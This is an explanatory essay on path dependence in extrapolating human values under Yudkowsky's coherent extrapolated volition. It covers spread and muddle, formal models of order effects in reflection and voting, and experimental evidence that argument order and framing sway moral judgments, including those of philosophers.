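# Path dependence in reflection and the computing cost of sampling many extrapolations

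## Extrapolated volition and the meaning of spread and muddle

Extrapolating someone's values means working out what that person would want after learning more, thinking longer and talking things over with other people. In moral philosophy, the idea is a theory of what people mean when they ask what is right. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is a candidate goal for very powerful systems, because people's stated wishes often rest on mistakes and nobody has managed to list everything humans care about.

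Both uses depend on there being something the person would want, but there may be several such things. Someone who hears two good arguments in one order could settle on a view they would have rejected had the order been reversed. This is path dependence, where the conclusion depends on the route reflection takes, even when every route covers the same material. Simulating the person's reflection once then finds one possible result and doesn't show how many others there are. Repeating the simulation would find more of them, but each run uses computing power, and simulating years of human thought would probably take a lot of it.

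Much of the discussion in AI starts from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He wrote the essay at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay is informal and full of jokes, contains no algorithm, and by his own account was obsolete within two days. But Yudkowsky saw that an extrapolation might not have one answer, and he named some of the ways this can happen.

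### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's running example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on A, though in an obvious sense he wants B, because it has the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition." A helper who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A has followed his instructions without helping him.

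The case is easy because only one plain fact separates the real Fred from the Fred who knows where the diamond is. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from some invented islands and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, skills he has never heard of, and views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs, so one starting point could lead to several answers. (Everett branches are the parallel histories of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which begin the same and diverge through chance events at the smallest scale.)

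Some of Fred's wishes do carry over. Fred has no idea what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covers the solar system with paperclips. It is hard to imagine that learning more would change his mind.

Nobody can read a volition directly off a brain, so the AI needs a procedure for estimating what Fred would want. The procedure combines the AI's information about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain state or only a rough model of his mind, with its information about the world. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic". He adds that the name does not guarantee a good estimate, since it could also be given to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and then interprets the waving of the leaves.

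When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said the AI tries to approximate the result of inserting new knowledge into a person's mind, having the person think for a year, or seeing what the person believes after fifty more years of growing up. A *run* is one complete course of such reflection, simulated or predicted, from a starting state to a stopping point. Its *endpoint* is the set of values or judgments at which it stops. In the box case, the run is trivially short because Fred learns only one fact, and the endpoint is a wish for box B. In the AI code case, the run covers years of Fred's life.

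A full run of CEV has to cover conversation and social influence as well as private thought, for all of humanity. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", because a person who makes every decision alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to who that person would become among others. The run also has to allow for people's wishes about their own characters. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and if he did, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

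The essay sets no fixed stopping point for the extrapolation. Yudkowsky treats its length as something the AI might adjust, so the amount of computation a single run needs is partly a matter of choice.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three quantities to describe how firm an extrapolated wish is, and he calls them ad hoc. He gives no units or formulas for them.

*Spread* is variation in what the extrapolated person would want, where several results are possible and probable. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on variables that the AI cannot determine. Yudkowsky lists three kinds of variable: some are random at the quantum level, some are fixed but unknown, and some would take too much computing to work out. If you would predictably want the banana, or predictably not want it, there is no spread.

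Better measurement reduces the spread that comes from ignorance of fixed facts, and more computing power reduces the spread that comes from intractable computation, but nothing reduces the spread from quantum chance. A spread of 30% therefore depends partly on the person and partly on whoever is predicting, and Yudkowsky does not separate the two. Another source of spread is the order in which a simulated Fred meets the arguments. This is neither quantum noise nor a hidden fact about Fred, because whoever designs the run chooses it. Yudkowsky's general definition is broad enough to include this source, but his examples of causes are not.

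*Muddle* is self-contradiction within the extrapolated wishes. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you got none. You would then object whatever the AI did. Fred is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant on finding box A empty. In that case, he has no wish on this question that anyone could satisfy.

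*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once somebody explained it. At medium distance, you would need a long education before the wish looked obvious in hindsight, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At long distance, your present self would find the wish incomprehensible. Distance alone does not determine how many endpoints there are. A very long extrapolation could reach the same incomprehensible endpoint every time, and a short one could reach two different endpoints because of a trivial difference.

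More reflection can either increase or reduce spread. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become carries that doubt into every later choice, and Yudkowsky thinks it could affect hundreds or millions of them. But the wish to be better can also make a choice more predictable. His example is a person torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City who would move to Australia if they were nicer.

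Spread and muddle are easy to mix up in practice, because both can show up as an even split. Take a hundred runs of somebody's next day. In half of them the simulated person receives a banana and in the other half the person does not, and the AI records only whether the person then wants one. Say the answer is yes in about fifty runs. Two quite different people could produce that figure. Ann's taste for bananas depends on how the day happened to go, and has nothing to do with whether she got one. Ben is the person in Yudkowsky's example, who wants a banana exactly when he has none. The difference appears once the AI takes each run and works it out under both options:

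| Run | If given a banana | If refused a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, first run | wants it | wants it |
| Ann, second run | does not want it | does not want it |
| Ben, first run | does not want it | wants it |
| Ben, second run | does not want it | wants it |

Spread is disagreement between runs (down a column), and muddle is contradiction within a single run (along a row). Each of Ann's runs produces a clear instruction, but the instructions differ. Ben's runs all agree, but none contains an instruction the AI could carry out to his satisfaction. Another hundred runs would give a better estimate of how often Ann wants a banana, but would produce the same complaint from Ben each time.

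Finding the muddle also takes computation, but the amount grows with the number of options the AI compares, because it has to follow each one from the same starting state. Once it has done that for Ben, repeating it gives it no new information.

Reflection can also turn muddle into spread. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like these. One way to help such a person is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. That might resolve the contradiction, but their answer might also vary wildly with how somebody explains the problem to them. Muddle would then have become spread, because each run would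 end in a consistent preference but the runs would disagree. In that situation, the article recommends falling back on something simpler, such as offering all three toppings at once and seeing which one the person takes.

### What the AI should do when spread is high

Yudkowsky's first rule is to leave options open. Some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions it has not yet made. Where this makes events unpredictable, he wants the AI to take the spread into account and wait for people to decide, so a wide spread over a question becomes a reason for the AI not to intervene.

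Under another rule, the AI needs more agreement to steer people into a narrow slice of the possible futures than to rule a narrow slice out, so its positive instructions weaken faster than its prohibitions as agreement falls. This makes some sense, because steering towards one good outcome closes off far more futures than blocking one bad outcome. Yudkowsky calls the required agreement coherence. He means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are free of muddle and spread on the point at issue and no strong disagreement stands against them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%.

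Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive today could understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to get people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The example combines spread (the 80%) with distance (the incomprehensible reason), and Yudkowsky doesn't say how much each contributes. It is unclear what he would say if the probability were still 80% but everyone could understand the reason.

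Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. When the chaos is too high, an AI early in its development must not guess. It must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky took part of this back in the same essay. He came to think that his rules about coherence and influence could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, because an AI that needs broad agreement for every large step also needs it to adopt better rules. So he demoted them to features that a later arrangement might include, and allowed them into the initial design only if they did not make it too hard to replace. The asymmetry between "do this" and "don't do that" is therefore more a suggestion about a possible later system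 than a fixed part of CEV. The ban on guessing is more firmly part of CEV, since he repeats it in his answers to readers' questions, where he calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no".

An AI that followed these rules would need to know different things about the spread for each one. To leave an option open, it has to notice that a second endpoint exists and is reasonably probable. To weaken a positive instruction by the right amount, it needs at least a rough idea of how the probability is divided among the endpoints. To decide when to stop and call somebody, it has to compare the chaos with a threshold, which Yudkowsky does not specify. One simulated history is not enough for any of these tasks, because it has a single endpoint and doesn't show whether other possible histories would end the same way.

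### Computing the spread

The fullest discussion of the point is in Yudkowsky's essay, in his answer to the fifth of the readers' questions, which is on a different topic. The question is whether an AI could model people well enough without simulating them in such detail that the simulation itself becomes a person. He answers that people can imagine one another, at least approximately, without creating anybody new, and that perfect simulation is impossible anyway because quantum events would make the real person and the simulated one diverge, regardless of computing power. The exception would be people who already existed as software, on hardware sealed off from the outside world. Even for them, there would be no perfect way to extrapolate humanity before running the process.

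Yudkowsky says this is why he speaks of *predictable* extrapolations, meaning abstract properties of the outcome that a powerful AI could forecast with reasonable confidence. An AI might be unable to predict what one individual would decide but still predict, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition. In the same passage he speaks of "figuring it both ways and computing the spread", and of leaving options open where the volitions do not converge.

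Yudkowsky concedes that enough spread could raise the chaos to the point where it "kills CEV as a solution". We could then no longer speak of what humanity wanted, even for the limited purpose of emergency first aid. His answer to the ninth question similarly says that the dynamic does not force people's volitions to agree, and that it may find nothing humanity can be said to want. Before the AI accepted that result, he would let it change how far it extrapolates or switch to a second order of evaluation, meaning the order in which it takes up its own questions (for example, which of Fred's desires should count, and then what those desires recommend). If neither attempt produced coherence, the AI should report failure.

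The later Arbital restatement is more confident. It says that if extrapolation gives incoherent answers in some places, the AI should ignore those places. For example, people might all want not to be turned into paperclips but differ widely about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. If the answers are incoherent *everywhere*, Arbital recommends concluding that somebody has picked a silly way to construe a volition and ought to rethink it. This has some merit, since it would be surprising if no reasonable method could establish that people prefer not to be turned into paperclips. But that case is about as easy as such cases get, so it is little evidence about whether agreement extends to questions on which thoughtful people already differ, where extrapolation would be needed most. The same page also warns against trying a dozen definitions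 until one gives a coherent answer, because that definition would probably be the one with the best-hidden flaws.

Yudkowsky later said that "coherent" marks the parts of a volition on which the AI should act. The word has caused some confusion because it is natural to read it as a prediction that extrapolated volitions will cohere, which he said he did not mean. His 2008 post *The Meaning of Right* drew the objection that a person's moral conclusions might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, or on their mood at the time. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a well-built AI ought to act only where coherence exists.

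Elsewhere in the same thread he wrote that CEV normally combines the volitions of many people, but that one could also extrapolate a single person into a spread of outcomes and look for coherence within that spread. Agreement between different runs of Fred would then replace the agreement between different people in the original proposal. Freds who had written incompatible AIs could still all agree about the paperclips.

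Other papers prefer not to rely on extrapolation producing a coherent result. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that flourishing can "be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint". *Position* (2026) makes the related objection that using what humanity would want as the standard of correctness "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It instead proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which are useful for almost any set of goals and which people can check today.

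Anyone who wants to extrapolate volition by Yudkowsky's rules has to know the spread, because he says explicitly that the AI extrapolates a range of possibilities and not "the answer". He does not say that the AI must find this range by repeatedly simulating everyone's reflection and counting the results. "Figuring it both ways" could mean two full runs, or it could mean reasoning about two possibilities, just as we can work out that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads without tossing it.

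The LessWrong wiki's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the AI as recursively iterating its prediction of what people would want. This iteration extends a single course of reflection, so it differs from sampling, which reruns the whole reflection from the start.

Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about precision. He thought many fine details of individual minds might only add to the spread, or might never cohere enough with the rest of humanity to matter. For emergency first aid, as opposed to deciding humanity's future on its behalf, he thought extremely crude modelling from very little information might be enough to predict some aspects of the result. He was also relaxed about some of the remaining arbitrariness, joking about which random seed the AI would start from and not minding that several final designs might be acceptable.

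An AI may still be able to learn the spread with little computation if it can predict where reflection leads without carrying out the reflection. The intractable variables on Yudkowsky's list are a reason to doubt that it always can. When it can't, the obvious method is to carry out the reflection many times and see where each run ends. If one run takes C units of computation, N independent runs take N × C, and parallel hardware shortens the wait without reducing the total. So when does a faithful extrapolation require many times C?

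## How the order of considerations can decide the conclusion

Even an AI that had a perfect readout of Fred's brain and could simulate it exactly would have to present the arguments to him in some order. Whether that order affects his conclusion depends on how the arguments interact.

We can treat Fred's views at any moment as a state *s*, and each consideration he meets (a fact, an argument, an imaginary case) as an operation that turns one state into another. If he meets *a* and then *b*, he ends in the state *b(a(s))*. If he meets *b* first, he ends in *a(b(s))*. The two considerations commute if these end states are the same for every state *s* he could start in. If every pair commutes, the order makes no difference, because swapping neighbours often enough turns any order into any other. Path dependence therefore requires at least one pair that does not commute. One such pair isn't always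 enough, since something Fred learns later may lead him to the same views either way.

### Why ideal Bayesian learning has no order effects

Bayesian conditioning is the standard account of how an ideal reasoner learns from evidence. The reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by a number that measures how well the evidence fits that hypothesis, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Jacobs (2025) gives a short proof in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* that these updates commute. Updating on *p* and then on *q* has the same effect as a single update on the product *p × q*, which is the same in either order.

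Jacobs's example starts from a guess about the mix of four bird species in some area. One year's count finds 200 robins, 150 crows, 50 sparrows and 100 woodpeckers, and the next year's finds 100, 150, 100 and 50. Multiplying each probability by the count and rescaling gives these figures:

| Species | Starting guess | After first count only | After second count only | After both, in either order |
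|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.250 | 0.387 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| Crow | 0.333 | 0.387 | 0.462 | 0.514 |
| Sparrow | 0.250 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.086 |
| Woodpecker | 0.167 | 0.129 | 0.077 | 0.057 |

The reasoner's views halfway through depend on which count came first, but the final views do not.

Under some rules for learning, the order of the evidence affects the conclusion. One is Jeffrey's rule, a variant of ordinary conditioning for experiences that leave the reasoner unsure, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. It sets the probability of a proposition to whatever value the experience suggests and adjusts everything else to fit. If one glimpse makes Fred 80% sure that the cloth is green and another makes him 30% sure, he ends at whichever figure came last. Many philosophers want the order of evidence not to matter, and they also want the import of an experience always to depend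 on background assumptions. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both demands. The second demand seems hard to give up for moral arguments, whose force surely depends on what the listener already believes.

The proof also leaves out much of Fred's reflection. An ideal Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so a purely logical argument teaches it nothing. Fred does not know the consequences of his beliefs and would spend much of any long run working them out. Learning new facts need not produce order effects, so if Fred's reflection has them, they must come from something else. Two likely sources are commitments that bind his later steps and ties he has to break arbitrarily.

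### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

A person can reason validly at every step and still reach opposite conclusions from the same starting views, depending on the order in which they consider the questions. List (2004) models this in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. The agent, a person or a group, has an initial disposition on each proposition, meaning the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. They take the propositions one at a time. If the propositions they have already accepted settle the next one, they accept what follows, whatever their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule and thinks it suits courts that follow precedent and governments that would lose credibility by breaking a promise.

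In an earlier working paper of the same title, List (2002) imagines a man who is inclined to accept five claims:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.
- It is justifiable.

If he begins with the two claims about freedom, he has to conclude that national service is not justifiable. He then accepts that national service reduces crime but has to deny that reducing crime would justify national service. If he begins with the two claims about crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable and then denies that young people should be free to decide their own plans. He has the same dispositions both times and makes no logical mistake.

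The order mattered because his dispositions conflicted before he started, although he never accepted both a claim and its direct negation. List proves that, in general, two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if some of the agent's dispositions together imply it and others together imply its negation. In a weaker kind of path dependence, some orders produce a verdict and others leave the question open. This happens when the dispositions are consistent but the agent is not disposed to accept everything that follows from them. The order makes no difference for someone with neither fault, and List leaves it as an empirical question how many such people there are.

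The smallest interesting case has three propositions: *p*, "if *p* then *q*", and *q*. The conditional is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Consider three views, each of them consistent, and the majority verdict on each proposition:

| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | yes | yes | yes |
| View B | yes | no | no |
| View C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

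The majority row contradicts itself, since *p* and the conditional together imply *q*. Now let the majority settle each proposition in turn unless earlier decisions already imply an answer. There are six possible orders:

| Order | What the earlier decisions force | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, conditional, *q* | accept *q* | same as view A |
| conditional, *p*, *q* | accept *q* | same as view A |
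| *p*, *q*, conditional | reject the conditional | same as view B |
| *q*, *p*, conditional | reject the conditional | same as view B |
| conditional, *q*, *p* | reject *p* | same as view C |
| *q*, conditional, *p* | reject *p* | same as view C |

The majority view is adopted on the first two propositions considered and rejected on the third, whichever proposition comes third. The six possible orders therefore lead to three different endpoints, with two orders leading to each, and every endpoint is internally consistent.

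An AI that ran all six would still need a combining rule, which turns the endpoints of many runs into one verdict. The obvious rule is to go with the majority on each proposition. The AI accepts *p* in four of the six runs, accepts the conditional in four, and rejects *q* in four, so the majorities reproduce the contradiction it started with. A larger random sample of orders would only estimate the two-thirds majorities more precisely. The AI could accept *p* and the conditional and infer *q*, but that amounts to choosing one of the orders. It could also adopt the most common endpoint as a whole, but here all three endpoints are equally common.

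This example applies most directly to a group, because the dispositions come from a vote among three views. Reading the views as parts of one mind, perhaps Fred's competing loyalties, is a fairly loose interpretation, since nobody has shown that people settle questions by an internal vote. The case for path dependence in a single person doesn't depend on this interpretation. List's proof requires only that the dispositions conflict, and the example of the man with views on national service involves no internal vote.

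Changes of wording can affect conclusions through the same mechanism. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the model to framing effects, where presenting the same problem differently changes someone's choice. On their account, the presentation affects the order in which the person considers background propositions, which then affects their verdict on the question at issue. If so, an AI that randomized the order of arguments but always used the same wording could still steer Fred unintentionally.

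Reconsidering his earlier commitments would not be enough to lead Fred to a single answer. A good objection to using the priority-to-the-past rule for extrapolation is that an idealized Fred would notice the conflict and reconsider a commitment he made only because one argument happened to arrive first. But to be consistent, he must give up one of his three dispositions, and views A, B and C each keep two of them. By that count they are equally good repairs, so he needs some further standard for comparing them.

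### Weighing everything at once

Reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy, is one attempt at such a standard. Nelson Goodman first described it for logic, and John Rawls later named it. You start from your judgments, look for principles that explain them, revise the judgments that don't fit, revise the principles again, and stop when the two agree. Descriptions of the method are usually vague about how to make these revisions. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a model that a computer can run.

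The model has a fixed pool of sentences and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. The agent's commitments *C* are the sentences they currently accept, and *C₀* are the ones they started with. Commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but never a sentence together with its negation. The theory *T* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. An achievement function scores each combination:

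*Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)*

*A*, for account, measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. *S*, for systematicity, is higher when a theory has many implications and few principles. *F*, for faithfulness, falls when the agent drops or denies an initial commitment. The three weights add up to one.

In each run, the agent alternates between holding the commitments fixed while it picks the highest-scoring theory and holding the theory fixed while it picks the highest-scoring commitments, starting with the theory. If the current choice is among the best, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, it picks the best option, choosing at random if several tie. Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run stops, because each change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

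Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- *s₁*: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- *s₂*: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *s₃*: A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
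- *s₄*: You must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The last sentence implies the first and third but contradicts the second. The agent starts with the first three, which many people find plausible. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

In the theory step, the agent adopts *s₄* as the only principle. This scores about 0.94 by the published formulas, even though *s₄* conflicts with the judgment about diverting the trolley. In the commitment step, the agent gives up that judgment and accepts *s₄* itself, which raises the score to about 0.99. Keeping all three judgments as separate principles never scores above 0.91, because three principles that imply little else are unsystematic. It would beat the final state only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. Because there are no ties, every run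 ends in the same place, though someone may well think the agent has given up the wrong judgment.

Ties occur in other cases. One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences, where *s₁* implies *s₃*, *s₄*, *s₅* and the negation of *s₆*, and *s₂* implies *s₅*, *s₆*, *s₇* and the negation of *s₄*. An agent who starts with *s₃* to *s₇* has no reason to prefer *s₁* or *s₂* as a principle. At the first step, a theory containing *s₂* and *s₃* ties with one containing *s₁* and *s₇*, so the agent chooses at random. It ends up denying *s₄* if it chooses the theory with *s₂*, and *s₆* if it chooses the one with *s₁*. Both endpoints have the highest possible score. If the agent had started out denying *s₆*, the symmetry would have been broken and there would have been only one endpoint.

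Freivogel measured how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentences, their negations, and five to eight arguments. He gave each structure two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 setups. When a run reached a tie, the program followed every branch instead of picking one. He counted only full equilibria, which are endpoints with the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly the agent's commitments.

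Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 reached only one, and the other 3,181 (23%) reached several from the same starting point. These endpoints were rarely complete opposites. In a second set of simulations, only 8 of 30,879 starting points had endpoints that, taken together, both affirmed and denied every sentence in the pool.

Agents with different starting points also ended up closer together than they began. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had a single endpoint, 648 (27%) shared it. Freivogel also found that the two agents could pool their commitments without contradiction in 7% of the pairs at the start and 31% at the end. The gain was small on a finer measure that compares the two agents sentence by sentence. He attributes the convergence to the demand for systematicity, because it leaves agents with fewer attractive theories to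 choose from.

The 23% is not an estimate for people. As Freivogel notes, ties are the model's only source of path dependence. At each step the agent compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, at once, so it makes no series of small adjustments whose order could matter. Exact ties also arise fairly easily when the score depends on counting seven sentences. They would probably be rarer if Fred held each judgment with its own strength, although a little noise could still decide a near-tie. Freivogel expects realistic problems to have more endpoints, partly because they are so much larger. One detailed application of reflective equilibrium, to the precautionary principle, involves more than a hundred elements, which would allow over 3¹⁰⁰ positions, too many for a person or a computer to compare at once.

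People normally consider cases one at a time, and *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models reflection this way. In the model, each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case plus a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a new case clashes with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision. Once the agent has classified a case, the verdict stands and limits every later change to the principle, much like the priority-to-the-past rule.

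Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten agents who never talk to each other. When the agents share a starting principle and the same intuitions, they are in effect ten runs of one person. Such agents could still diverge. A little randomness in how they handled clashes between principle and intuition was enough, even when they saw the cases in the same order, and they diverged more when the orders differed. Having more intuitions also increased the number of endpoints, because each clash is another chance to diverge. The agents reached few endpoints when they shared almost everything, including the order of cases and a firm habit of resolving clashes in the same way.

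The ban on revisiting old verdicts probably exaggerates the divergence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imposed it to guarantee that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but a careful person would sometimes revisit a verdict. Still, real reflection probably falls somewhere between the two models. Fred can reconsider his earlier conclusions, but not all of them every time he hears something new.

### Why n! orders need not mean n! endpoints

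There are *n*! (*n* factorial, or 1 × 2 × … × *n*) ways to order *n* considerations. Ten considerations have 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. There are usually far fewer endpoints than orders. If each order led to a different endpoint, learning the range of results by simulation would be hopeless.

There can be far fewer endpoints than orders, partly because many considerations don't interact. Suppose that Fred meets ten considerations and only two of them don't commute with each other. Then only the order of those two matters, so the 3,628,800 possible orders lead to at most two endpoints. With twenty considerations that form ten separate pairs of this kind, there could be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endpoints, which is still a tiny fraction of the number of orders.

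There is also a limit on how many endpoints can exist. If an endpoint is a list of yes-or-no verdicts on *n* propositions, there are at most 2ⁿ of them. For twenty propositions this is about a million, so on average each possible endpoint would have to absorb more than two trillion orders. Logical connections between the propositions lower the limit further. (The limit does not apply if endpoints include finer differences, such as how strongly Fred holds each value.)

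*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) shows which endpoints are possible when majority decisions are made in sequence. A consistent view is the endpoint of some order if and only if no other consistent view keeps all its agreements with the majority and adds another. If each logical constraint links only two propositions, as in "anyone who accepts this must accept that", there is just one endpoint for any set of opinions. The constraint in the earlier example links three propositions, *p*, the conditional and *q*, which is why the order could matter.

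Nehring and colleagues also work through a case with four options. One third of the voters rank them *a, b, c, d*, another third *b, c, d, a*, and the rest *c, d, a, b*. The group builds its own ranking by voting on one pair of options at a time, except where earlier votes already settle a pair. There are six pairs and therefore 720 orders, but only five endpoints. The paper does not give the number of orders behind each one, but the case is small enough to count:

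| Final ranking | Orders that produce it |
|---|---|
| *b, c, d, a* | 348 |
| *a, b, c, d* | 116 |
| *c, d, a, b* | 116 |
| *c, a, b, d* | 96 |
| *d, a, b, c* | 44 |

The last ranking puts *d* above *c*, although every voter prefers *c* to *d*. This happens when the votes for *d* over *a*, *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* all come early enough to place *d* above *c* before the group votes on that pair directly. The group seems unlikely to want this ranking on reflection, so an AI that found it might have good reason to discard it. The endpoints also aren't equally common, so a few runs with random orders would probably find the ranking that 348 orders produce but could easily miss the one that only 44 produce.

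## Order and framing effects measured in people and language models

The models of reflection in which order decides the conclusion show that path dependence is possible, but not how often it happens in people. Psychologists have measured this, usually by giving two groups the same moral problems in different orders or wordings and comparing their answers.

### Order, framing and learning

Order effects are changes in judgment caused only by the sequence in which someone meets the considerations, and framing effects are those caused only by how the considerations are worded or presented. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of framing, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third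 chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same options were described in terms of deaths (400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies), only 22% did.

If Fred switched programmes because he found out that the one with the certain outcome had failed elsewhere, he would have learned something, and an extrapolation ought to include changes like that. Learning isn't always easy to separate from an order effect, because people can also learn from the order in which they read cases. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may notice, on reading about a bystander who diverts one, that the bystander also kills a person. But everyone in an order experiment eventually reads every case, so if learning were the whole explanation, the two groups should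 agree by the end. The answers people give after reading all the cases are therefore the most useful for detecting path dependence.

### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases in varying orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tabulates the figures for one pair of cases, which compared a harmful act with a harmful failure to act. Order changed the share of people who rated the two as equally bad by 13 percentage points among philosophers, 19 among other academics and 11 among non-academics. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism in ethics, it changed the share by 21 points.

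In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman published a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which gave expertise and reflection a better chance to reduce bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases in random order. One was always Switch, where someone diverts the trolley. The other was either Push, where someone shoves a person into the trolley's path, or Drop, where someone pulls a lever that drops a person there. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

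| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Order therefore had little effect on Push and a fairly large effect on Switch. On average, people thought Switch was slightly good when they rated it first and slightly bad when they rated it second. They also tended to match their rating of Switch to the case they had just rated. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

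The philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics, although the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion about them, were no less susceptible than other philosophers. The ethics professors looked more susceptible to order, with 26% rating the two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other, against 42% and 52% for the remaining philosophers. That difference could easily be chance, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared many subgroups.

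Half the participants also read an instruction to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. The order effect was just as large for them, although the extra thought did change their opinions, since 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others.

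The disease problem gave similar results. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The psychologist David Mandel defends such answers by suggesting that people may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two wordings would convey different facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same influence on the second problem each person saw, but answers to that problem were closer to an even split.

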